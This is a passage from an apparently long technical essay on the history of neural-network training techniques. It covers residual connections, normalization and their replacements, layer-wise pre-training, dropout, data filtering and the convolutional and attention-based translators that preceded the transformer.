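The size of the signal can't be the whole explanation, though. Normalization also keeps the signal at a constant size, and He and colleagues used it in their plain networks. They checked the gradients and found that the gradient sizes were healthy.

In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) look instead at how the cosine similarity between two inputs changes as they pass through the network. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a wide ReLU network with standard random weights, one layer turns a similarity of 0 into 1/π, or about 0.32. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.87 after 10 layers and 0.99 after 50. At that depth,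 the last layer receives nearly the same vector for every image, so gradient descent has little information for telling the images apart.

Layer normalization after each ReLU prevents this but creates the opposite problem. When two inputs are almost identical, each layer multiplies the gap between their similarity and 1 by π/(π − 1), or about 1.47. Over 20 layers the gap grows by a factor of about 2,000, so two nearly identical pictures can end up with seemingly unrelated outputs. Martens and colleagues cite a prediction that batch normalization has a similar effect and also makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. Kaiming He and colleagues saw no sign of such gradient growth in their plain networks, perhaps because 34 layers are too few.

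Residual connections and normalization work much better together. With normalization, the signal entering the i-th residual block has a variance of about i, and the block adds 1, so its relative contribution is about 1/i. Later blocks therefore change the signal very little initially, and the similarity between two inputs changes slowly with depth. De and Smith published this explanation in 2020, five years after batch normalization and residual networks appeared.

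### Removing normalization and keeping the shortcut

If normalization helps mainly by keeping each block's contribution small, smaller initial weights should have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues' method, Fixup, uses such weights. At each training step, all the blocks of a residual network change its output in much the same direction, so with L blocks, each should supply only 1/L of the intended change. For blocks with m weight layers, Fixup therefore multiplies the standard initial weights by L^(−1/(2m−2)). With 50 blocks of two layers, the factor is 0.14. Fixup also sets the last layer of each block to zero, so that every block initially passes its input through unchanged, and adds a few single-number multipliers and offsets.

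After one pass through CIFAR-10, a 10,000-layer network with Fixup did as well as a network with batch normalization at the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to train such deep networks for longer. The table shows their results for a fully trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Mixup is a way to reduce overfitting by training the network on blends of two images.

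| ResNet-50 | Test error |
|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 23.6% |
| Batch normalization and Mixup | 23.3% |
| No normalization, standard initial weights | 31.5% |
| No normalization, Fixup | 27.6% |
| No normalization, Fixup and Mixup | 24.0% |

The Fixup networks fitted their training images better than the normalized ones did, so most of the gap in test error came from overfitting, which normalization had been reducing as a side effect. Mixup removed most of the gap, but 0.7 points remained.

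Zhang and colleagues replaced layer normalization in a transformer with Fixup and found no loss in translation quality. Both versions scored 29.3 BLEU from English to German. On a smaller German-to-English dataset, Fixup scored 34.5 and layer normalization 34.2. Training with Fixup was stable and just as fast. Chen and colleagues had left open whether other adjustments could make up for the loss of layer normalization, and for the transformer, changing the initial weights was enough.

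Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, set out to do better than batch normalization. They listed four things it does in a residual network and found a substitute for each:

- It keeps each block's contribution small. Their blocks instead calculate h + α·f(h/β), where β is the predicted standard deviation of h and α is typically 0.2. Each block then adds only 0.04 to the variance, as in the last row of the variance table.
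- It removes the positive average that ReLU gives to its outputs, which otherwise makes different images look more alike with every layer. They rescale each unit's weights to have an average of zero.
- It reduces overfitting, because the averages over each batch are noisy. They use strong dropout and heavily distorted training images.
- It keeps training stable with large batches. They limit each unit's gradient to a small fraction of the size of its weights, usually 1%.

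The limit on gradients was new. An earlier version without it had matched networks with batch normalization at 1,024 images per batch but did worse at 4,096.

The resulting NFNets reached an accuracy of 86.5% on ImageNet, a record for networks trained without extra data. When Brock and colleagues added batch normalization to the same designs, accuracy fell slightly and training took 20 to 40% longer. The larger models also became unstable, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. The 20 to 40% figure is a fairer estimate of how much batch normalization slows training than the 8.7-times speedup they advertise over EfficientNet-B7, which compares two different designs and favors NFNets because they suit AI chips much better.

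Removing batch normalization helped most when data was plentiful. After pre-training on 300 million images, a ResNet-50 scored 79.5% on ImageNet without batch normalization and 78.1% with it, and the gap was about a point for larger ResNets. Smith and colleagues later matched vision transformers using NFNets, which don't use batch normalization.

Whether NFNets have abandoned normalization depends partly on the definition. They rescale each unit's weights by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues count any method that uses such statistics as normalization, whether it applies them to activations or to weights. By that definition, Fixup uses no normalization, while NFNets still normalize, but they do it to the weights instead of the activations.

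Transformers now have an even simpler substitute. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalization layer with

DyT(x) = γ·tanh(α·x) + β

where training sets α, β and γ. The function leaves small values almost in proportion and squashes large ones. Normalization layers have a similar effect, but DyT treats each number separately and never calculates a mean or a variance. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) credits DyT with performance at the level of normalization. It then describes a large search for better functions, which led to one based on erf, the curve that also appeared in the comparison of Adam and SGD. This function did better than layer normalization and RMSNorm in tasks that included image recognition, speech and DNA sequences. The advantage seemed to come from better generalization, not from a closer fit to the training data.

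Normalization can also be removed after training. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) cites work that fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, to run without normalization, which raised its loss by about 0.03. If the loss was around 3, that is a 1% increase, and offsetting it would take about 20% more compute, using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050. The trained model hardly needed normalization, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 XL could have been trained without it.

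### Removing the shortcut

The plain networks of He and colleagues are the simplest test of removing the shortcut while keeping normalization. Highway networks use a different form of shortcut, in which gates like those in an LSTM control how much of the signal bypasses the layer for each input. The gates have their own parameters, and when a gate closes, its layer becomes an ordinary layer with no shortcut.

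On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer highway network with 2.3 million parameters had an error of 7.54%, and a 32-layer residual network with 0.46 million had an error of 7.51%. In the residual network paper, Kaiming He and colleagues also noted that highway networks had not shown gains from depths above 100 layers. The training setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but adding a block's input directly to its output seems to have been simpler than using gates and to have needed fewer parameters.

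In transformers, the attention blocks depend on their shortcuts far more than the feed-forward blocks do. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites experiments with vision transformers in which removing the shortcut around attention made training fail completely, while removing the one around the feed-forward blocks did only modest harm. A likely reason is that attention averages over tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Stacking many attention layers would therefore make all the tokens alike unless something, such as a shortcut, preserved the originals.

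*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) reports higher training error without residual connections at 2, 6 and 10 layers on a sentiment task. But the layers came from a pre-trained model whose residual connections were then removed. If the layers had learned to work with those connections, the test exaggerates how much worse a network designed without them would perform.

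An ordinary layer can also replace the shortcut if it is wide enough. With ReLU, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so two neurons with opposite weights can pass a value through unchanged. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* uses this to show that a feed-forward block with N neurons and a shortcut for d numbers is generally equivalent to one with N + d neurons and no shortcut. N is usually 4d, so removing the shortcut takes 25% more neurons. A residual connection around a feed-forward block is therefore unnecessary in principle for representing a function, though this doesn't show that training would find the equivalent weights.

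A 2017 method called Looks Linear sets the initial weights of a ReLU network so that the whole network is linear before training. It does this by doubling the width of each layer and pairing the neurons. Martens and colleagues tried it and had trouble with optimization. They suspect the pairing is too delicate, because small changes in the weights can suddenly make a layer much less linear.

### Removing both

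In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers, without residual connections or normalization, by using orthogonal initial weights. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors, so even a long chain of such matrices preserves each vector's length and the angle between any two vectors. Random weights of the right average size don't preserve these angles.

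Orthogonal initial weights made training much faster. A 4,000-layer network that started with them classified 95% of handwritten digits correctly after 10,000 steps, while one that started with ordinary random weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

Orthogonal weights alone were not enough for good accuracy on new images. When Xiao and colleagues spread the weights over the whole filter, image details faded with depth, and a 2,048-layer network scored about 70% on CIFAR-10. They then placed all the nonzero initial weights at the center of each filter, so that each layer initially mixed the channels at each position without blending neighboring positions. With this change, the 10,000-layer network scored 82%, and the number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth.

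A 50-layer version that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9%, compared with 93.0% for the 56-layer residual network of He and colleagues. Some of that gap comes from the training recipe, since Xiao and colleagues deliberately left out common techniques such as lowering the learning rate during training. They also used tanh instead of ReLU, and their result was about as good as the best they could find for any tanh network. Still, extra depth stopped helping somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. They concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably define a better class of models, in addition to making training possible.

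Martens and colleagues came much closer to matching standard networks with Deep Kernel Shaping, which calculates in advance how the whole network will change the size of a signal and the similarity between two inputs. The method then scales and shifts the input and output of every activation function so that the network doesn't make all inputs look alike or erase the similarities between them, and stays somewhat nonlinear. These adjustments don't change what the network can represent. They made even the sigmoid function usable in very deep networks.

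On ImageNet, ordinary SGD trained networks with residual connections but no normalization about as fast as standard ResNets. Networks with neither needed a stronger optimizer, K-FAC or Shampoo, to match that speed. Both optimizers estimate how the loss curves as groups of parameters change together, so they need more computation per step than SGD. K-FAC alone could not readily train a standard deep ReLU network without residual connections or normalization, and even with earlier initialization methods, training was slower than for a ResNet. Better optimizers therefore closed the speed gap only after Martens and colleagues had improved the network's state at initialization. Accuracy on new images remained slightly below that of standard ResNets.

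Normalization may help throughout training, not just at the beginning, by making the loss smoother, which would permit larger steps. Networks that replace batch normalization with better initial weights generally train more slowly under SGD, except perhaps with small batches. The explanation also fits the experience of Brock and colleagues, who needed to limit the gradients once batches became large.

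Removing residual connections and normalization slowed training more in transformers. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* cites a 2023 result that transformers without either can train if their attention is specially modified, but need about five times as many steps to perform equally well. At the growth rate used earlier, compute increases fivefold in about 14 months. That estimate assumes that the factor stays the same in larger and deeper models, which is doubtful.

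*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that newer work by Ji and colleagues achieved competitive results with transformers that have no residual connections. Their method chooses the initial attention weights so that the network doesn't stretch or shrink signals too unevenly. Very deep versions are still hard to train. A practical reason to keep trying, according to the paper, is that without residual connections the values inside a transformer roughly follow a bell curve, with few extreme ones, so developers can store them with fewer bits and lose little precision.

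### New designs for the residual path

Most recent work on the residual path tries to improve it, not to remove it. A standard transformer has a single stream to which every layer adds its output. Hyper-connections use several parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them. *xHC* (2026) writes the update as

X_(l+1) = H_res·X_l + H_post·F(H_pre·X_l)

where the rows of X_l are the streams at layer l and F is the attention or feed-forward block. H_pre combines the streams into the block's input, H_post distributes its output among them, and H_res mixes the streams themselves. In an ordinary residual network, there is one stream and all three are equal to 1.

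Hyper-connections improved pre-training noticeably for little extra compute, but they brought back the original problem because the signal now passes through a product of all the H_res matrices, and nothing keeps that product near the identity. If the mixing enlarges the signal by 5% per layer, 100 layers enlarge it about 130-fold. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes severe training instability as a result.

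DeepSeek fixes this by requiring that the entries of H_res are never negative and that every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the total over all streams stays the same. The product of such matrices is another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model with four such streams, adds another correction because repeated amplification could still produce extreme values in very deep networks. These designs show how much modern training relies on an unobstructed path, since training broke down when developers loosened that path and they then restored its essential property.

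Attention Residuals, which the Kimi team introduced in 2026, depart further from the original. In a standard transformer, the input to a layer is the sum of the token's embedding and all earlier layer outputs, each with a weight of 1. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), Attention Residuals replace this sum with a weighted average. Each layer compares a learned query with the normalized outputs of all earlier layers and uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.

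This removes the fixed addition, but every layer still connects directly to every earlier one. It also uses normalization to stop large outputs from dominating the weights. It is a more flexible kind of shortcut, so it is not evidence that networks can do without one.

This flexibility takes more memory, because the model has to keep the earlier outputs instead of a running sum. A version that uses less memory groups the layers into blocks, adds up the outputs within each block, and applies the weighted average to the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that does this with blocks spanning four transformer layers. A simple implementation of the full method would have needed three times the normal memory for stored activations during training, but recomputing the attention outputs when needed brings this back to normal.

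### The component or its function

Normalization looks replaceable in every experiment here that kept the residual path. Its substitutes all keep the signal and each block's contribution within a moderate range. They need some tuning and, for images, stronger measures against overfitting, but they can save training time. The choice between versions of normalization also seems to matter little, since Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of less than a factor of 2.

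Residual connections have been harder to replace, at least in transformers. They aren't necessary in principle, since networks have been trained without them, but those networks have needed more steps, an optimizer that needs more computation, or a very careful choice of initial weights. The successful methods also still start from a network that passes its input through largely unchanged. This starting point, along with moderate signal sizes, seems necessary in practice, and adding a layer's input to its output is the easiest known way to get it.

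Researchers might not have found the substitutes if residual connections and normalization had not existed. But the shortcut itself would probably have appeared soon even without residual networks, because highway networks also had one, and He and colleagues trace simpler shortcuts back to early work on neural networks.

The mathematics behind the initialization methods did not need residual connections. Saxe and colleagues studied orthogonal weights in deep linear networks in 2013, before batch normalization, and Xiao and colleagues built on that work and on later theory about plain random networks. But residual networks had shown that hundreds of layers could be useful, and without that example perhaps few people would have tried to train networks with 10,000.

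Most replacements for normalization, by contrast, came from studying normalization. Brock and colleagues worked from a list of normalization's benefits. Fixup's multipliers imitate normalization's effect on the size of the weights, and Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the learning rate used with batch normalization. DyT came from noticing that the outputs of normalization layers trace a curve like tanh. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) later derived DyT from the formula for RMSNorm.

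DyT needs only a tanh and a few learned parameters, so it could have run on 2015 hardware. It appeared ten years after batch normalization, perhaps partly because normalization worked so well that researchers had little reason to look for alternatives. Without normalization, they would have had a much stronger reason to look, but no trained normalization layers to copy.

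## Techniques dropped as models and datasets grew

Large models still use residual connections and normalization, or substitutes that serve the same purpose. But developers have dropped several other techniques that researchers once considered essential, mostly because more data or compute made them unnecessary.

### Training one layer at a time

The first of these was layer-by-layer unsupervised pre-training. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) reports that researchers had apparently not managed to train deep networks before 2006. That year, *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh) introduced a method that learns one layer at a time without labels. The resulting weights are the starting point for a slower procedure that adjusts the whole network.

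Many later versions used autoencoders. An autoencoder computes hidden values h = f(Wx + b) from its input x and is trained to reduce the error in reconstructing x from h. Researchers trained one layer this way, froze it, trained a second layer to reconstruct the first layer's hidden values, and so on. They then discarded the parts used for reconstruction, added an output layer and trained the whole network on labeled examples.

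According to *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, pre-training may work because the network learns simple features first and builds more abstract ones on top of them. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* suggests another explanation, that pre-training guards against overfitting because the starting weights it produces limit which solutions gradient descent can reach. The paper compares this effect to early stopping, which ends training before the network starts to memorize its examples. If the second explanation is right, pre-training should matter less as the amount of labeled data grows.

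### Plain networks on graphics processors

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks needed pre-training or just more training time. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They trained networks without convolutions, using plain gradient descent without momentum.

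The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it misread 35 of the test digits. The previous record was 39 errors, set by a convolutional network with pre-training. A difference of four digits could easily be luck, but a much simpler method had at least matched the record. A network with nine hidden layers misread 44.

Training the best network took 114 hours on a graphics card, which was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The same training would have taken about six months on the processor. This is one of the clearest cases of compute replacing an invention. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that advances in hardware might matter more than advances in algorithms.

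The result depended on data augmentation as well as compute. Before each pass through the data, Cireşan and colleagues rotated, stretched and warped every image in a new way, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. They credit this with letting such a large network do well on new digits. Augmentation used the extra compute to produce new training examples, whereas longer training on the original 60,000 images would probably have led to overfitting.

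### ReLU and more labels

A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found a replacement that needed no unusual amount of compute. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, they compared ReLU with an older activation function, tanh. The table shows the percentage of errors on four image collections.

| Collection | Labeled training images | ReLU, pre-trained | ReLU, not pre-trained | Tanh, pre-trained | Tanh, not pre-trained |
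|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 49.96 | 50.86 | 50.79 | 52.62 |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 81,920,000 | 32.86 | 32.64 | 35.89 | 36.46 |
| NORB (photographs of toys) | 233,172 | 16.46 | 16.40 | 17.66 | 19.29 |

Pre-training helped the tanh networks on every dataset. It helped the ReLU networks a little on the two smaller datasets but not on the two larger ones, where ReLU networks without pre-training also beat tanh networks with it.

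Pre-training still helped when labels were scarce. When Glorot and colleagues used only a small part of the labels in NORB, the ReLU network with pre-training did much better than the one without it, but the gap shrank as they added labels and disappeared when they used all of them. They also trained networks to predict star ratings from restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labeled reviews and 300,000 unlabeled ones. The typical error was 0.75 stars with pre-training and at least 0.83 without.

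In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (2014), Paine, Khorrami and colleagues compared pre-training with data augmentation and dropout, two other ways to reduce overfitting. They pre-trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and varied how many had labels. With 50 unlabeled images for every labeled one, pre-training raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, augmentation by 2.7 and dropout by 0.6. All three together raised it by 15.9 points, so they were not interchangeable when labels were scarce. When every image had a label, pre-training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. This drop may not be general, because pre-training raised accuracy by 0.9 points in a related test that also had every label but added shifted copies of the images.

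Adding labeled images raised accuracy far more than any of these three techniques did. With none of the techniques, accuracy rose from 44.3% with 100 labeled images per class to 80.2% with 5,000.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) accepted that pre-training was no longer necessary for the best results, but argued from a review of earlier papers that it still made training easier and improved performance on new data.

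Cireşan and colleagues trained deep networks without pre-training while using tanh, and Glorot and colleagues did so on an ordinary training budget. These were separate methods, so pre-training was one of at least three workable ways to train deep networks.

Developers of language models also call their main training stage pre-training, but they train all the layers at once to predict the next token. Unlabeled text is far more plentiful than labeled text, and Glorot and colleagues and Paine and colleagues found pre-training most useful under that condition. So the layer-by-layer procedure disappeared, but starting with unlabeled data became more important.

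### Why a single pass needs fewer safeguards

Overfitting mostly comes from training on the same examples repeatedly. The first time a model trains on a passage, the passage hasn't yet influenced its parameters, so the loss on it measures how well the model predicts new text, just as the loss on held-out text does. On average, the gradient from that first pass points toward better predictions of new text. On later passes, the parameters already reflect the passage, and part of the gradient goes toward memorizing it.

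The LSTMs that Melis and colleagues tuned in 2017 made many passes through small datasets, and dropout was an important part of their training. Large language models have usually trained on most of their text only once. Duplicate documents still cause some repetition, but there is much less overfitting for techniques like dropout to prevent, and these techniques still have drawbacks. Dropout, for example, limits the model to part of its network at each training step.

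Early stopping has little use when a model makes a single pass through its training data. The held-out loss normally keeps falling, so developers train until they have used up the planned compute or text. They also have less reason to augment their data when they can use new text instead of altered copies of old text.

Label smoothing moves a share of the target probability, typically 10%, from the correct token to the whole vocabulary. A model that fits these targets perfectly gives even a completely predictable token a probability of only about 90%, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, to the loss on that token. "Attention Is All You Need" used label smoothing because it improved translation scores, even though it made perplexity worse. Label smoothing is less appealing for a model that developers judge by its loss. Models also learn appropriate uncertainty without it, since similar passages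 in ordinary text continue in different ways.

### Tests of dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline of dropout. The original 2012 version switched off half of the values. From 2018 to 2020, the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 switched off 10%, and the 2023 report on LLaMA doesn't mention dropout.

Developers had stopped using dropout without much published evidence, so three researchers compared models trained with and without it. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile. The models without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, but only slightly better on a test of logical inference. Higher dropout rates hurt performance more. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training,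 which had helped in earlier work on other networks, also made the models worse.

Liu, Bauer and Manning turned dropout back on when they fine-tuned BERT for question answering, because fine-tuning made more than one pass through a small dataset.

There is some evidence against abandoning dropout entirely. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) studied models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Dropout helped when data was scarce, as expected, but they also found that it may improve the fit somewhat when data is plentiful. This is a tentative result for small models, and the larger Pythia experiments suggest the opposite.

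This change in practice can distort comparisons between old and new architectures. When Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout from a small LSTM, its loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. By the scaling exponent they fitted for LSTMs, that is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute. The estimate is rough because both losses are higher than those the fit covers, and dropout is probably most harmful in such a tiny network. But it is about as large as the 7.9-fold advantage they measured for the modern transformer over the LSTM at small scale. If they had trained the LSTM with the old recipe, including dropout, they could have greatly exaggerated the transformer's advantage.

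Modern training methods still use some of the older techniques. Gundlach and colleagues set dropout to zero in their modern transformer, following common practice, but kept gradient clipping and weight decay. Weight decay probably remained in use because it does more than prevent overfitting. When normalization follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights doesn't change the normalized output, so an update of a given size has less effect as the weights grow. Weight decay limits this growth, which keeps training from slowing down.

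### When text runs out

The case for a single pass depends on having enough text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute spent on pre-training grows fourfold each year. If parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the ideal amount of training text doubles every year. Developers will eventually have to repeat their text many times.

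Kim and colleagues imitated that future by limiting training data to 200 million tokens and allowing unlimited compute. With the usual recipe, the loss first fell with more passes over the data, then rose as the models overfitted. Larger models didn't solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when the number of passes was tuned for each size. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier proposed a formula in which extra passes never raise the loss, but they had excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

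Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. At each step, the AdamW optimizer shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the learning rate that suited the largest models, the usual setting removes 0.01% of each weight per step, and the best setting removes 0.32%.

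With the new settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The 3.43 is not the irreducible loss of the text. It is the lowest loss that this recipe can reach with 200 million tokens, however large the model, and another recipe can go lower. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, did so. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit of 3.43, and the estimated limit for an unlimited number of them was 3.34. When Kim and colleagues gave each member more passes and less weight decay, the estimate fell to 3.27. Each member then overfitted more, but the members presumably made different mistakes, which averaging partly removed.

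By their estimate, the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble of very many, very large models, even with infinite compute. That number comes from extrapolating several fitted curves, but the reversal appeared directly in the runs. A guard against overfitting slightly raises or lowers the compute needed when text is unlimited, but when text is fixed, a model trained without one can reach a point where more compute makes it worse. The guard's benefit then can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute.

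Ensembling can also help large models during fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text, an ensemble that made repeated passes through 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method did with 73 billion.

### Filtering the training text

Filtering training data is a newer technique that may also become less useful with scale. Developers usually collect web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and discard most of them as low quality. This helps at current scales. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, while the creators of a newer, heavily filtered dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

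In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested data filtering when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Contains common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
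| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar filters | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and scores quality | 2.1% | 14 million |

The experiment used models of different sizes, each trained on either the unfiltered sample or one of five filtered versions, with as many passes as were useful. Loss was measured on three cleaner collections of text. At low compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of ever overtaking most of them.

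Large models tolerated even deliberately corrupted training data. Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled at random. A model with 330 million parameters performed better with these documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the real text eight to one, and even that run was still improving. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

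They explain the effect of size with a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If it has enough capacity for all of them, the useless tasks don't interfere with the useful ones. If it doesn't, everything it leaves out adds to its error. False statements would still do harm, because a model trained repeatedly on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a small check of four subjects, Mohri and colleagues found more than ten times as many documents supporting the correct answers to exam questions as contradicting them.

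The scarcity of filtered text partly explains the result. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which a large model exhausts quickly. A bigger sample leaves more filtered text, so it takes more compute before training on the unfiltered text gives better results. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the unfiltered text to do better than it did on RefinedWeb when the sample had 670 million tokens, three passes when it had 2 billion and ten when it had 10 billion.

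Mohri and colleagues predict that the crossing point for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would come near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest pre-training runs. If compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would take more than five years to reach that level. Two extrapolation methods gave similar answers, but both start from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full archive. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

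There is more direct evidence for a gradual loosening of filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of text to keep rose with compute, from the top 3% toward the top 10%. The share grew as C^0.14 in one collection and as C^0.25 in another, where C is compute, so ten times the compute raises it by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Forethought therefore cites filtering as a possible example of a gain that shrinks with scale, unlike the transformer's gain over the LSTM, which grows.

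### What scale can replace

Techniques that make up for scarce data or compute become less useful as data and compute grow, while those that allow a network to use more of both remain useful. One way to tell them apart is by their effect on training error. Dropout and augmentation mainly reduce the gap between training error and error on new examples, which more data also reduces. Residual connections lower the training error itself, and more images would not have reduced the high training error of He and colleagues' deep networks without these connections.

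Batch normalization both stabilizes training and reduces overfitting, so image networks that replaced it needed extra augmentation or dropout. Language models use little weight decay when text is plentiful, but it becomes crucial when text is scarce. Adam barely reduces compute in small-batch training, but it makes the large batches used in big training runs practical.

Researchers could not always tell at the time what a technique contributed. In 2006, layer-by-layer pre-training seemed necessary for training deep networks at all, but five years later they trained well without it when labels were plentiful. A 2012 review, *Representation Learning*, raised the question of why nobody had discovered this earlier. Cireşan and colleagues had already given part of the answer when they noted that training a large plain network for long enough could take weeks or months on an ordinary computer.

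## What the history of 2012 to 2018 shows about alternatives and hardware

Cireşan and colleagues set their record with an old kind of network because they had a fast graphics processor (GPU). By June 2017, when the transformer appeared, fast GPUs and most of the transformer's parts were common. Several groups were already building language systems that processed all the words in a sentence at once. Judging by their dates and scores, they came close to the transformer, though some of the closest work was by people who later helped invent it.

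### Attention with and without recurrence

In September 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translator and raised its English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU. The original translator's score dropped sharply as sentences got longer, but with attention it held up even for sentences of 50 words or more.

Neural networks could produce good translations without attention. Bahdanau and colleagues note that Sutskever and colleagues had come close to the best conventional systems that year using LSTMs without it. Bahdanau and colleagues' own model, which used attention, scored 28.5 after longer training, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system, and was slightly ahead only on sentences with no rare words.

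By June 2016, a group at Google had built a network without recurrence for a simpler task. The network in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It first uses attention to match each word with related words in the other sentence, for example "cannot sleep" with "awake". A feed-forward network then compares each word with its matches, and another combines the comparisons into an answer.

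This network ignored word order, yet its 86.3% accuracy equaled that of the best LSTM-based system, which had about nine times as many parameters. Letting the words within each sentence attend to one another, an idea from an earlier paper on LSTMs, raised accuracy to 86.8%. But matching words is often enough to get the right answer on this task. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog in it, the network wrongly predicted that the dog was pulling the carriage.

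Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both the 2016 network and the transformer. According to a note in the paper by Vaswani and colleagues, he proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. The 2016 network therefore shows that researchers at Google were developing the idea, but it is weaker evidence that an independent group was about to find it.

### Convolutional translation and the transformer

The closest outside rival came from Facebook in May 2017, a month before the transformer. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) replaced recurrence with stacks of convolutions in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, partly to make better use of GPUs. Each convolution combines a few neighboring words, and each added layer extends the span of words covered. Their system, ConvS2S, translated nine times as fast as Google's recurrent GNMT, even on a weaker GPU. However, when it translated into French,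 each new word could depend directly on only about the last 25 words of the translation.

ConvS2S already had several of the transformer's other parts. It used residual connections, added position information to the word vectors, and applied dot-product attention to the source sentence in every decoder layer. Using attention in only one of the five decoder layers lowered the translation score by 0.3 to 1.4 points, depending on the layer.

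Gehring and colleagues also trained their translator using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. In place of layer normalization, they normalized the weights, chose their initial size carefully, and multiplied the sum in each residual block by √0.5 to keep its variance steady. So by 2017, a competitive deep translator could work without either of these landmark inventions, though it still needed some form of normalization.

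Researchers at Google were also still improving LSTMs. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (January 2017) describes a mixture-of-experts layer placed between LSTM layers. Vaswani and colleagues compared these systems with their own. Scores are in BLEU, and compute is in FLOP.

| System | German score | German cost | French score | French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
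| LSTM with experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

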